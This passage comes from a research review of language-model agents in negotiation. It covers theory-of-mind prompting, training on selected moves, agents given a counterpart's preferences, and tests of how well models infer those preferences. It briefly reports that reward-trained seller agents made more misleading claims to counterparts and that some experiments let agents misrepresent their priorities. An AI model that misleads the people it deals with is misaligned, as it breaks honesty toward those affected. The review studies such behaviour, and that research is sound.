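With the prompt, the agent first wrote down some mental states and then, in a separate step, its next remark. Most of what it wrote was about the partner, but between a fifth and a third was about itself. Another model, GPT-5-mini, then read the conversation and rated how far each agent had achieved its goal, from 0 to 10. Both agents were normally the same model with the same method. These are the average ratings:

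| Model | No added step | Prompt to write mental states | Trained on remarks only | Trained on mental states and remarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.25 | 5.93 | 6.60 | 6.84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.26 | 7.30 | 7.43 | 7.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.11 | 6.67 | 6.88 | 7.48 |

The prompt clearly helped two of the three models and made little difference to Qwen2.5-7B. On the 14 hardest situations, it helped all three by 0.3 to 0.6 points, and it also raised GPT-5-nano's score from 6.24 to 6.67. The judge also rated the agents' relationships after the conversations as better with the prompt than without it.

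It is hard to say why the prompt worked here when it failed so badly in the job interview. The models are roughly similar in size. One difference is that Hwang and colleagues asked for the mental states and the remark separately, so the model didn't have to fit everything into one template. Another is that many of the situations reward an agent for being considerate. A compromise over a blanket is easy to think of once the agent has written that its friend is cold, and requires no arithmetic.

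The scoring method may matter even more. Hua and colleagues calculated utility from the terms of the deal, but here a language model judged whether a conversation had gone well, and it might give some credit for sounding thoughtful. Human raters checked a small sample of the judge's explanations and found 84% of those about goals valid, which is decent but leaves room for that bias. There was also no control arm in which the agent wrote something else before speaking, such as a plan, so it is again hard to separate the effect of attention to the partner from that of extra thinking.

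### Choosing the reasoning that works

The last column of the table shows a method called ToMAgent, or ToMA. For each of several hundred conversations that had just begun, the model wrote two guesses at the mental states and two possible remarks for each guess. The researchers simulated up to four more turns for each combination of guess and remark, and another model rated how well both agents had done. They kept the combinations with an average rating of at least 9, or the best one if none reached 9, and trained the model to write those mental states and remarks.

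The method keeps guesses that lead to good conversations without checking whether they are true, so it could keep a mistaken idea about the partner if that idea happened to produce a helpful remark.

Hwang and colleagues compared ToMA with the same models trained on the selected remarks without the mental states, a comparison that most trained systems of this kind lack. Qwen2.5-3B gained 1.59 points over its untrained version with the mental states and 1.35 without them. The mental states added more for Llama 3.1 8B, at 0.60 points. On the hardest situations, they added between 0.6 and 0.8 points for all three models. As in Hua and colleagues' results, training on good moves helped, and training on the reasoning behind them helped somewhat more.

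So far, though, both agents had the same training, and their ratings were averaged together. To see who benefits, Hwang and colleagues paired their agents with ordinary Qwen models of four sizes, from 3 to 32 billion parameters, in the hardest situations. They report the agent's own rating and the average for the pair, from which we can work out the partner's. These figures are averages over the four partners:

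| Agent | Agent's own rating | Partner's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B with the prompt | 3.85 | 6.24 |
| Qwen2.5-3B with ToMA training | 3.77 | 6.59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with the prompt | 4.02 | 6.86 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with ToMA training | 4.29 | 6.84 |

On average, training the smaller ToMA agent improved only its partner's results, and training the larger one improved only the agent's own, although Hwang and colleagues say that a ToMA agent improves both. The selection method may explain the first finding, since it gave the partner's success the same weight as the agent's own. A small model that learns to find agreeable solutions might accept whatever a more capable partner proposes, much like the first-order programs in the Colored Trails simulations that conceded to a stubborn counterpart.

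These differences are small on a ten-point scale. The ratings for goals varied by about 0.13 across repeated runs, so the larger agent's gain of 0.27 is probably real, while the smaller agent's loss of 0.08 is probably noise.

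## Experiments that hand the agent its counterpart's preferences

A theory-of-mind prompt asks an agent to infer its counterpart's goals. Researchers can instead state the actual goals in the agent's prompt. If the agent still bargains no better, poor guesses about its counterpart weren't its only problem, and a prompt that only improves those guesses is unlikely to help. Sivakumaran and colleagues' Overcooked agent benefited a great deal from knowing its partner's actual intention and next action. But the two cooks share a goal, so knowing the partner's next action nearly determines the agent's own. A car seller who learns that the buyer wants fast delivery still has to decide what to ask for in return.

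An ideal decision-maker can't do worse by learning more, because it can always ignore the information and act as before. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, trace this point to a 1953 paper by David Blackwell. The point also applies to a negotiator whose counterpart is unaware of the extra information. Such a negotiator must be using correct information badly if it does worse with it than without it.

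### Buying a car with a list of the other side's priorities

The most detailed experiment of this kind comes from researchers at the software company Salesforce. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had a buyer and a seller negotiate ten terms of a car purchase: price, delivery date, down payment, trade-in value, model, colour, interior, warranty, service plan and accessories. In each trial, they gave each agent random private weights for these terms. One seller, for example, cared most about a high price, then about selling a sedan, then about including annual service. A contract's value to an agent, U, is the weighted sum of its terms, which the researchers rescaled:

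utility = (U − U of the worst possible contract) / (U of the best − U of the worst)

Each prompt sorted the agent's own preferences into critical, important and flexible ones, but the agents never saw the weights. Some agents also received the same kind of list for their counterpart, repeated at every turn. The researchers ran 100 negotiations for each arrangement with Qwen3-235B, then repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1. Both are open models that reason in writing before they answer.

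| Who had the other side's list | Qwen: buyer | Qwen: seller | Qwen: joint value | Qwen: no deal | DeepSeek: buyer | DeepSeek: seller | DeepSeek: joint value | DeepSeek: no deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 1.096 | 13% | 0.640 | 0.411 | 1.051 | 11% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 1.106 | 12% | 0.627 | 0.448 | 1.075 | 5% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 1.120 | 22% | 0.710 | 0.395 | 1.105 | 10% |
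| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 1.148 | 14% | 0.681 | 0.440 | 1.120 | 8% |

Giving the list to the Qwen seller alone raised the buyer's utility by 0.069 and lowered the seller's by 0.044. The buyer's gain is more than three standard errors, but the seller's loss is less than two and could be chance. These averages seem to leave out failed negotiations, and counting those as zero would cancel the buyer's gain.

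The DeepSeek results are more convincing on this point. The buyer gained almost exactly as much (0.070), and the failure rate hardly changed. The seller's loss shrank to 0.016, which is well within the noise. With both models, then, an informed seller did no better for itself, while its buyer got better deals. An informed buyer made no clear gain with either model.

When both sides had the information, joint value rose with both models. The whole increase went to the buyer with Qwen, while buyer and seller both gained a little with DeepSeek.

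Buyers did better than sellers even when neither side had a list. When the two sides wanted different options for terms such as the model, interior, warranty or service plan, the Qwen buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases, depending on the term. Sellers didn't get a higher price in return. The average price differed by less than $1,000 between deals where the seller conceded on the model or interior and deals where the buyer did.

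### What the agents wrote and what they offered

To check whether the agents had taken in the list, Cosentino and colleagues had a language model extract claims about the counterpart from the agents' written reasoning. A claim counted as correct if it named one of the counterpart's five most heavily weighted preferences and got the direction right. By the middle of the negotiation, informed Qwen buyers scored above 0.7, well ahead of uninformed ones. Informed sellers took longer to reach that level. This was an easy test, since the answers were in the prompt, but it rules out that the agents overlooked them.

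Some of the reasoning also included the start of a plan. Before any offer, one informed buyer correctly named the seller's three main priorities and added that it could push on the trade-in and down payment, which mattered little to the seller. Testing whether such written beliefs drive a model's offers requires measurements inside the model.

Cosentino and colleagues then compared each offer with the same agent's previous one on two measures. "Concession" is how far the offer moved towards what the agent believed its counterpart wanted. "Own gain" is how far the offer moved in the agent's favour, averaged over the agent's top priorities.

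Suppose a seller has written that the buyer wants a bigger trade-in allowance, and it raises the allowance it offers from $4,000 to $6,000. The allowance can range from $0 to $10,000, so the concession is 0.2. The seller's own top priorities are price and delivery date, and its own gain is the average of its gains on those two. If it also raises the price from $36,000 to $39,000, a tenth of the price range, and leaves the delivery date unchanged, its own gain is (0.1 + 0)/2 = 0.05. If it raises only the allowance, its own gain is zero. If it raises the allowance and cuts the price by $3,000, its own gain is −0.05.

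An agent that trades well should have a positive own gain when it concedes. With Qwen, own gain on those turns was typically near zero or negative, and it tended to be lowest for an agent that had the list when its counterpart did not. DeepSeek sellers also conceded without compensation, but DeepSeek buyers facing an informed seller sometimes made a small gain. Qwen buyers tended to resist what they thought the seller wanted, while DeepSeek buyers and the sellers in both models tended to go along with what they thought their counterpart wanted.

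An agent can bargain well and still have a negative own gain. A seller who opens at $50,000 and comes down to $46,000 in four steps has a negative own gain on price at every step, even if $46,000 is an excellent result. The measure also misses trades that take more than one turn, such as conceding on delivery now in return for a price agreed earlier. Comparing informed with uninformed agents helps, since ordinary haggling lowers the score for both, but the final deals are better evidence than the individual turns.

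In 123 Qwen negotiations over a sedan, the final price closely followed the first price that either side proposed and had little to do with how heavily each side weighted price. Cosentino and colleagues see this as anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number mentioned. That is plausible, but an agent that knows only that price is "critical" can hardly adjust its bargaining to the exact weight, and an agent that opens boldly may also hold out longer. The researchers would have to set the opening price at random to measure its own effect.

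### A template for making trades

If agents know what the other side wants but give things away, it might help to make them write down a trade before each offer. Cosentino and colleagues tested this with a template in which both agents had to write a term to concede, a term to demand in return, and a package of the form "I'll give them this if they give me that". They measured how far the resulting deals were from the Pareto frontier, so smaller distances are better.

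| Condition | Qwen: distance | Qwen: no deal | DeepSeek: distance | DeepSeek: no deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lists, no template | 0.084 | 5% | 0.109 | 8% |
| No lists, template | 0.095 | 5% | 0.120 | 7% |
| Both have lists, no template | 0.053 | 13% | 0.074 | 11% |
| Both have lists, template | 0.058 | 20% | 0.066 | 13% |

The lists brought deals clearly closer to the frontier with both models, but the template made no measurable difference. The higher failure rate for Qwen agents given both the lists and the template may be noise, because Qwen with neither failed in 13% of negotiations in the first experiment and 5% here, although the set-up appears to be the same.

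In one negotiation, the buyer offered a 15% down payment in exchange for a $7,000 trade-in. The seller replied by offering accessories if the trade-in went back to $5,000. Each package makes sense by itself, but the seller's reversed the trade-in increase the buyer had asked for. The template had no instruction to respond to the other agent's package or plan beyond the next offer. It also added little to the ordinary prompt, which already included advice to concede on flexible items to win on critical ones.

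### Is strategy what the agents lack?

Cosentino and colleagues conclude that language-model agents can model a counterpart but don't reliably turn that knowledge into strategy. Their prompts support this in one respect, because informed sellers gained nothing even though the list of their counterpart's preferences came with advice on how to exploit it, such as demanding something in return for whatever the counterpart needed most.

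But because the list and the advice always came together, we can't tell what the list would have done alone. Agents also couldn't follow the advice to use the counterpart's walk-away point and offer just enough to be accepted, because the list didn't include that point. A seller can't work it out from knowing that the buyer cares about fast delivery. The walk-away point was the worst contract the counterpart could sign, so a seller who knew it could have asked for almost anything.

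The agents' goal was also ambiguous. The prompt told them to maximize their own outcome, but also that "making a deal is important" and that they should seriously consider reasonable offers and not hold out for a perfect one. The sellers may therefore have been acting strategically to get a deal, using the buyer's priorities to find an offer the buyer would like. That would predict fewer failures among informed sellers, but the failure rate rose with Qwen and barely changed with DeepSeek.

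### When only the price is at stake

An earlier experiment seems to contradict these results. Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, had two copies of Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra haggle over the price of a single item, with the seller making the first offer. Their prompts described the agents as "strategic, aggressive" and set the goal of getting the best possible price. Informed agents also knew the counterpart's exact limit. If the seller's cost is c, the buyer's limit is v and the price is p, the measure of who won is

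price bias = (p − c)/(v − c) − 1/2

A bias of zero means an even split, and a positive bias favours the seller. When both agents knew both limits and were in a hurry to close the deal, the bias averaged about 0.28, so the seller took about 78% of the available gain. When only the buyer knew both limits, the bias fell to about zero. Deng and colleagues conclude that language models can exploit an information advantage, and that the buyer's advantage cancelled the seller's benefit from moving first.

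But the buyer knew the seller's cost in both conditions, while the seller knew the buyer's limit in only one. The result is good evidence that knowing the buyer's limit helped the seller a lot, but it doesn't show that the buyer's knowledge helped the buyer. To test that, Deng and colleagues would have needed a condition in which two equally hurried agents knew nothing about each other's limits.

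The sellers' opening offers may explain why knowing the buyer's limit helped. In the published example conversations, uninformed sellers with a cost of $1,000 opened at $2,000. If the buyer is willing to pay $2,900, the seller has given away $900 before any haggling. The averages above come only from negotiations in which the buyer's limit was at least $2,000, where sellers are most likely to open below it.

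Not knowing the counterpart's price limit can also make an agent ask for more. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) ran price negotiations with five newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Both sides submitted offers at the same time for up to six rounds, and they traded at the midpoint once the buyer's offer reached the seller's. With every model, the side that knew only its own limit took more than half of the gain. The buyer took between 58% and 70%, depending on the model, when only the seller knew both limits, and the seller took between 62% and 68% when only the buyer knew them.

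These uninformed agents knew the range containing the counterpart's limit, and they opened near the end that favored them. About two-thirds of their opening offers were beyond what the counterpart could accept, compared with 5% to 7% when both sides knew both limits. They then conceded a lot but still finished ahead. The informed agents opened a little less aggressively and conceded more than they did when both sides were informed. Knowing that a deal was possible may have made them more willing to settle.

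The prompts in these negotiations never told the agents to maximize their profit. Some even had them play characters who wanted less, such as a rice seller who wanted to make "a modest profit". *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a later test of agents that bargain for a user, pits them against a scripted counterpart that fully exploits a revealed limit. If the agent reveals its limit, the script offers exactly that amount and holds firm. The script is deliberately harsher than current language models. The paper cites Miceli-Barone and colleagues for the point that these models often fail to exploit a known limit.

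Erdogan and colleagues set a much clearer goal, telling agents to maximize their own payoff and that there was no extra reward for fairness or for reaching agreement. They tested ten models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. In the shortest version of their price game, one side made a single offer and the other accepted or refused. When the seller made the offer, telling only the seller the exact limits raised its gain with all ten models, compared with telling both sides only that a profitable price existed. When the buyer made the offer, giving the seller the same information left its gain unchanged or lower with nine of the ten.

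We would expect this in the ultimatum game, where only the proposer can use the other side's limit. With more rounds, the benefit varied from model to model. An exact price limit is therefore most useful to an agent that can turn it directly into a final offer. The sellers in Cosentino and colleagues' experiment had to turn a ranked list of preferences into a package of ten terms and then defend it over many turns.

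### Exact values instead of a ranking

Erdogan and colleagues also tested whether a ranking is too vague to exploit. In their trading game, two agents exchange units of two resources, and each agent prefers the one the other has more of. Suppose Ann has three units of X and one of Y, and Bob has one of X and three of Y. Ann values X at 45 and Y at 55 per unit, while Bob values X at 95 and Y at 5. If they swap three units for three, Ann gains 30 and Bob gains 270. If Ann gives one X for all three of Bob's Y, she gains 120 and Bob gains 80. The second trade lowers their joint gain from 300 to 200, but Ann's gain is four times as large and Bob is still better off than with no trade.

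Erdogan and colleagues gave both agents either rankings or exact values for each other's preferences, with the same instructions in each case. An agent with a ranking knows only which items its counterpart prefers, while one with exact values can also work out that the counterpart would accept a lopsided trade. They counted "extractive" counteroffers, which increase the proposer's gain while reducing the other agent's gain and the joint gain.

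With exact values, several models made more of these counteroffers. In markets where the second agent had more to gain from them, GPT-6 Sol's average rose from 0.63 to 1.50 per negotiation. The second agent's gain rose by 11.1 percentage points of the maximum joint gain, and the first agent's fell by 22.5. Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 also shifted gains towards the agent with the better opportunity, but the other agent lost more than that agent gained. Some current models can use a counterpart's preferences for their own benefit, so Cosentino and colleagues' conclusion doesn't extend to all language-model agents.

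With Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.3, however, both agents gained from the exact values. When there were ten resources to trade instead of two, exact values increased the joint gain with nine of the ten models. GPT-5.1's joint gain rose from 63.8% to 80.4% of the maximum. A ranking may not be enough to find the good exchanges among so many possible ones. The ten-term car purchase could have had the same problem.

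These results make it plausible that the vague list contributed to the car sellers' failure. They can't show how much the ambiguous goal mattered, because the trading instructions told the agent to act in its own interest in every condition. The instructions also included step-by-step arithmetic for comparing trades, which the car prompts did not.

### Training towards agreeableness

The car sellers may also have conceded because of their training. Developers commonly train language models to give the answers people prefer, and people tend to prefer agreeable ones. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) proposes this as a reason agents concede too early, separate from any failure of reasoning. An agreeable seller that learns what the buyer wants would know more precisely how to please the buyer, which fits the results for both Qwen and DeepSeek. The explanation fits GPT-6 Sol's behavior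 less well, unless a clear goal and exact numbers are enough to overcome the tendency to be agreeable.

If agreeableness is the problem, training a model on its own profits should reduce it. Miceli-Barone and colleagues did this with Qwen3-8B, a small model, using reinforcement learning that rewarded the agent only for its share of the gain. They trained buyers that knew the seller's limit, and with that information the trained buyer moved the price in its own favour by about 45% of the available gain. When only the seller knew both limits, the shift was 13% to 19%. The buyer seems to have learned to use the information, although it may also have done best in the situation it had practised.

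Trained sellers pushed the price up by similar amounts whether or not they knew the buyer's limit, so they seem to have become tougher in general. Their own gain rose when they knew the limit and fell when they didn't. They also made more misleading claims and lost more deals. In one version, the average price was above the buyer's limit, and the untrained buyer accepted a loss.

*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports a similar improvement in a larger model. Against a seller that begged for a higher price, a trained buyer based on Qwen3-30B earned an average reward of 0.70, while GPT-5.4 earned 0.38. Against an insulting seller, the rewards were 0.50 and 0.13. Training on results can evidently make an agent bargain harder, but it could do so either by making the model less agreeable or by teaching it to bargain. GPT-5.4 earned even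 less against the insulting seller, which suggests that sympathy for the other side was not its only weakness.

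## Tests of how accurately agents infer a counterpart's preferences

An agent that bargains with a stranger has to infer the other side's priorities from offers and conversation. In the car negotiations, Cosentino and colleagues found that agents without a list of those priorities inferred them better than chance but much less accurately than agents that had the list. A theory-of-mind prompt makes an agent write such guesses down, so their accuracy matters. To check the guesses, researchers need negotiations in which they know both sides' preferences but each agent knows only its own.

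### Negotiations with a known answer

In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues generated 40 such negotiations about job offers and supplier contracts. Each negotiation has five issues, with five possible settings per issue. Each side has a private table that divides 100 points among the issues, and the two sides never have the same top priority. They care equally about one issue but want opposite settings. Two issues are worth trading, because each side values one of them much more than the other side does. A fourth issue matters little to either side. On the last issue, both sides want the same setting and can agree once they notice this.

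Pairs of agents negotiated each scenario four times. The two models swapped seats, and their instructions either told them to describe their priorities truthfully or allowed them to misrepresent them. Of the 160 negotiations, 154 ended in a deal. The researchers could calculate the value of all 3,125 possible deals in a scenario, so they compared the agents' deals with random ones that both sides would have accepted:

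| | Agents' deals | Random acceptable deals |
|---|---|---|
| On the Pareto frontier | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Missed the setting both sides wanted | 76.6% | 75.2% |
| Joint value lost | 20.5% | 24.1% |

The agents lost slightly less value than random deals would have, but they were no better at reaching the frontier or at finding the setting they both wanted.

Li and colleagues then kept the transcripts fixed and had a model answer 2,880 sets of questions about them. In the basic version, the model read a transcript as if it were one of the negotiators, with that negotiator's own table in the prompt, and inferred what the partner wanted. It named the partner's top priority 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Its ranking of the partner's priorities had a correlation of 0.49 with the true ranking, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. It identified the shared interest 36.9% of the time.

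A theory-of-mind prompt asks similar questions, so these figures give a rough idea of how accurate an agent's notes would be. But the negotiating agents didn't have to answer the questions, so we can't tell whether doing so would have improved their deals. In the half of the negotiations where the model's answers were more accurate, agents captured the shared interest 26.7% of the time, compared with 18.8% in the other half. The joint value lost was about the same in both halves (20.0% and 21.3%). The higher capture rate doesn't show that better inference helped, because a clearer conversation could lead to both a better deal and more accurate answers.

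The model's estimates of its partner's walk-away value were off by 22.9 points on average. Each side's walk-away value was 30% of the most it could score. With 100 points in each table, both values should have been about 30, so the model could have got the answer right by assuming that its partner's value was the same as its own. When the prompt described the partner as senior, the average estimate rose by 1.10 points and the average error by 1.09, which suggests that the estimates were nearly always too high. An agent that thinks its partner will walk away from anything under about 50 points, when the real limit is 30, is likely to concede too much.

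### The projection test

Li and colleagues tested for projection as follows:

1. They gave a finished transcript to a reader that had not taken part in the negotiation but had its own table of points for deals of this kind.
2. In one version, the reader's table was the same as the partner's. In the other, the reader's priorities were opposed to the partner's.
3. In both versions, they asked the reader what the partner wanted.

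The reader named the partner's top priority 66.6% of the time when its own table matched and 51.6% when it was opposed, a difference of 15 points (95% interval 10.9 to 19.1). The transcript was identical in both versions, so a reader that relied only on the evidence would have given the same answer in both.

The higher figure doesn't mean that the matching reader understood the partner better. It could get the right answer by giving its own top priority. To get a rough idea of how often this happened, suppose that the reader gives its own top priority in a fraction f of cases, and in the rest it uses the transcript and is right with probability a. Then

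matching table: f + (1 − f)a = 0.666

opposed table: (1 − f)a = 0.516

so f is 0.15 and a is about 0.61. A real reader probably mixes the two sources in a less tidy way, but on this simple account it substitutes its own preferences about 15% of the time.

With an ordinary table, the outside reader was right 53.8% of the time, close to its score with an opposed table. This makes sense because the two negotiators never had the same top priority, so projection would normally have given the wrong answer. Projection is also a problem for bargaining, because the most valuable trades depend on differences in priorities.

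A prompt that asks for the counterpart's goals doesn't solve this problem by itself, since the reader projected while answering that question. Asking for a confidence rating wouldn't help much either. The model's average confidence was 0.537 when it identified the top priority correctly and 0.520 when it didn't, so an agent that ignored its less confident guesses would discard correct and incorrect ones almost equally.

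The reader seems to have assumed that the partner shared its priorities among the issues, but not that the partner wanted the same setting on each one. It recognized the shared interest about equally often with a matching table (34.1%) and an opposed one (35.3%). If it had assumed the partner wanted all the same settings, it would have found the shared interest every time, though it would have been wrong about other issues. The model may therefore have made two opposite mistakes, overestimating how far the partner shared its priorities and underestimating how compatible their interests were. Human negotiators often make the second mistake too.

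Li and colleagues suggest having an agent write down its guess about the partner before it sees its own table. A developer could do this by sending the conversation to a separate copy of the model that doesn't know the user's preferences. Nobody seems to have tested whether this improves bargaining. Eyal and colleagues found that telling people to take another person's perspective reduced projection in one test but didn't make them more accurate overall, so removing projection might not be enough to make an agent's guesses more accurate.

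### What one reader can show

The same model answered all 2,880 sets of questions, which weakens some of the other conclusions. When asked what the partner believed about its own top priority, the model matched the partner's reported belief 72.5% of the time, although that belief was correct only 51.2% of the time. Li and colleagues conclude that agents track the conversation much better than they track their partner's mental state. But the partner's "reported belief" was the same model's answer to a question about the same transcript, so the 72.5% match may show only that the model is good at predicting its own answers, not that it is good at modelling others.

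Similarly, telling the model that it was a participant in the negotiation gave it no advantage. It was only reading a transcript in both cases, so the result doesn't show whether actually taking part would help.

The projection result is more secure because it appeared with both models that wrote the partner's messages and in both seats, with an effect of 13.8 to 17.5 points across the four combinations. Rewriting the partner's messages in an assertive or an accommodating tone made a smaller difference (52.5% against 47.2%), and describing the partner as senior or junior made no difference to how often the model named the top priority. Reversing a whole table of preferences is a bigger change than rewording some messages, so tone may not matter less than self-interest in general.

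The paper doesn't name the model that read the transcripts or the two families of models that negotiated, so it's hard to know whether the best current models would do better. It also doesn't compare the model that read the transcripts with human readers. Some of the errors may be due to the transcripts, since even a perfect reader would often have to guess what an agent wanted most if the agent never revealed it.

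### Estimating preferences from offers

Long before language models, programmers of negotiating software had methods for estimating a counterpart's preferences from its offers. The Frequentist method assumes that negotiators rarely change their position on issues they care about. If a travel companion asks for Paris in every offer but switches between a hotel and a hostel, the method gives the destination a higher score than the accommodation. Each time an issue stays the same from one offer to the next, its score rises by 1 − t, where t is the fraction of the available time that has passed, so holding firm early counts for more than holding firm late. A later method, Scientist, compares groups of offers to reduce the effect of random changes.

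Kuru, Doğru and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Theory-of-Mind in Large Language Models Through Opponent Modeling*, compared these two methods with eight language models. Four scripted agents played 60 negotiations of up to 20 rounds in five settings. Each model saw one side's offers and estimated how much that side valued every issue and option. The researchers used the estimates to rank all possible deals and calculated the correlation with the true ranking. These are the results for the two older methods and three of the language models:

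| Setting | Frequentist | Scientist | o4-mini | Grok 3 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Fruit | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Energy | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Holiday | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Island | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Average | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

None of the eight language models had a higher average than the Frequentist method, which is little more than counting. o4-mini came closest, and GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged between 0.69 and 0.75. Kuru and colleagues nevertheless conclude that language models generally outperform the older methods. The best model matched or beat both older methods in four of the five settings, but which model was best varied by setting.

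Some of the language models were better than the two older methods, Scientist and Frequentist, at estimating how much a deal was worth to the other side, as opposed to how it ranked. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error averaged 0.17 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 0.20 for Scientist, 0.24 for Frequentist and 0.29 for DeepSeek R1. Accurate estimates could help an agent judge how small an offer its counterpart would accept.

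Unlike an ordinary theory-of-mind prompt, the instructions also told the models that early offers reflect what a party really wants and that issues that rarely change are important. The scripted agents mostly fit these rules, conceding gradually as time ran out. The test therefore shows that models can apply a good method for reading offers, but not that they would think of using it. The prompt also gave the models no preferences of their own that they could project onto the agents.

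*Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026) describes a system that combines a formula with a language model to infer preferences from both the numbers in the offers and the conversation. The system led to full agreement more often than using the numbers alone or asking a model to infer the preferences directly. It assumes that the parties are sincere, so a counterpart that bluffs might mislead it.

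### Reading human negotiations

*NegotiationToM* was an early test of whether models could follow what people reveal in a negotiation. It uses 395 campsite negotiations between people. After each round, the model has to identify each camper's high, medium and low priorities, and what each camper thinks the other's priorities are. If the campers haven't revealed something yet, the correct answer is "not given". The model gets credit only if all three priorities are right.

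GPT-4 with chain of thought was the most accurate model, scoring 63.3% on the campers' own priorities and 58.2% on their beliefs about each other. People scored 91.1% on both. GPT-4 got every answer about the campers' priorities right in 17.7% of conversations, compared with 75.4% for people. A common mistake among the models was to name an item when the correct answer was "not given". A model that made this mistake under a theory-of-mind prompt would write down a guess as if the counterpart had revealed it.

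The form of the question also made a large difference. Without chain of thought, GPT-4 scored 62.8% on the campers' priorities when one prompt contained all three multiple-choice questions. This fell to 40.0% when the researchers asked the questions separately and to 20.1% when they asked for a ranking. When asked separately, GPT-4 could identify the highest and lowest priorities but still fail to infer that the remaining item was in the middle. Newer models are less likely to make this mistake, but the results suggest that two prompts with the same purpose can produce beliefs of very different accuracy.

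*XToM* (Chan, Yim and colleagues, 2025) later tested more models on a subset of these conversations, both in English and translated into Chinese, German, French and Japanese. In English, Qwen3-235B with chain of thought scored 66.7% on priorities and 63.3% on beliefs. DeepSeek R1 did about as well, and GPT-4o scored 55.8% and 51.7%. The best scores were only a few points higher than GPT-4's on the full test, although the subset may have been easier or harder. DeepSeek R1's score on beliefs fell to between 52% and 57% in the other four languages.

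The correct answers in these tests come from graduate students who read the conversations. If a camper successfully bluffs about needing firewood, a model gets credit for believing the bluff. Cui and Lin (2026), in *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation*, instead compared models' guesses with the campers' actual private rankings:

| Method | Top priority correct | Whole order correct |
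|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 33% | 17% |
| Prompted model with 70 billion parameters | 63% | 37% |
| RoBERTa, an older and much smaller model, trained for the task | 70% | 49% |
| Model with 8 billion parameters, trained for the task | 76% | 54% |

The large model did much better than guessing, but much smaller models trained on this kind of conversation did even better. General language understanding doesn't seem to be enough to use the evidence fully.

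Cui and Lin also tested whether the large model was suitably uncertain. At each of 1,054 points in the conversations, they asked it for the camper's ranking five times and treated the share of answers for each ranking as its probability. They calculated the Brier score, which averages the squared errors of the six probabilities, so lower is better. The model scored 0.194, worse than the 0.139 it would have scored by giving all six rankings equal probability.

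A model that is always certain has to be right 58% of the time to match that score, because a certain answer scores 0.333 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. The large model apparently gave much the same answer each time, even when it was wrong. Five answers give only a crude estimate of probability, but the result fits the uninformative confidence ratings in *Mind or Message?*.

### Why the scores differ

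Some of the variation between studies comes from how easy it is to guess. Li and colleagues' reader had to choose a top priority from five issues, while a camper has only three. We can adjust for this by calculating

(accuracy − chance)/(1 − chance)

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers. The reader's 51% becomes 0.39, and the 63% that Cui and Lin found for the large model becomes 0.44. The two results are closer than they look, even though one involved conversations between models and the other between people.

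Lenient scoring can make a much larger difference. *MIND* (2026), a system in which agents with different preferences plan a trip together, reports 90.2% accuracy for inferences about the other agents, but it counts a guess as correct if it is within two points of the true value. On what seems to be a ten-point scale, an agent that always guessed 5 would be marked correct for any true value from 3 to 7. The correlation between guesses and true values was 0.69, which is good but less impressive than 90.2% accuracy.

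Lying should make preferences harder to infer, but there is little evidence about how much. Li and colleagues ran both honest and strategic negotiations but report the accuracy of agents' guesses only for the two combined. The deals lost 19.5% of joint value when agents had to be truthful and 21.6% when they could mislead, a difference that could be chance. Permission to lie may also have had little effect on what the agents said.

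In the largest recent test, the frontier models' guesses about their counterpart didn't improve as the negotiation went on. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, bargain over a price with a scripted counterpart. In every round, the models estimated the counterpart's price limit, how urgently it wanted a deal, and whether its stance was conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. For all the frontier models, the combined error stayed flat or increased over ten rounds. The largest errors were about stance.

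This may be partly because easy negotiations end early, leaving the more confusing counterparts in the later rounds. The result is still poor, because the counterpart's offers kept providing new evidence about its limit. Better models didn't reliably guess better. Grok 4.20 had the lowest average error, at 0.212, but the much older and smaller GPT-4o-mini had a lower error (0.251) than Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.271).

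## Evidence on whether a model acts on its beliefs about others

An agent can predict its counterpart's move correctly and still not use the prediction when it plays. In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues show this with rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that plays Rock 100 times in a row. The open models they tested soon predicted that the opponent would play Rock again, but kept choosing Rock, Paper and Scissors about equally often, so they won only about a third of the rounds.

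Choosing at random is the Nash equilibrium of this game and protects a player from an opponent who looks for patterns. Against an opponent who never changes, it misses a possible win in about two-thirds of the rounds.

### Literal and functional theory of mind

Riemer and colleagues call the ability to predict another agent "literal theory of mind" and the ability to adapt to it "functional theory of mind". They define the first as the distance between predicted and actual behavior, which in their experiments is the percentage of moves that the model predicts wrongly. They measure the second by regret, the reward an agent loses compared with the best possible play against that particular opponent:

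regret = (r*₁ − r₁) + (r*₂ − r₂) + … + (r*_T − r_T)

Here r₁ is the agent's reward in the first round, r*₁ is the reward from the best strategy, and T is the number of rounds. A win is worth 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. An agent that always beats Rock therefore has a regret of 0 per round, and one that plays at random has a regret of about 1.

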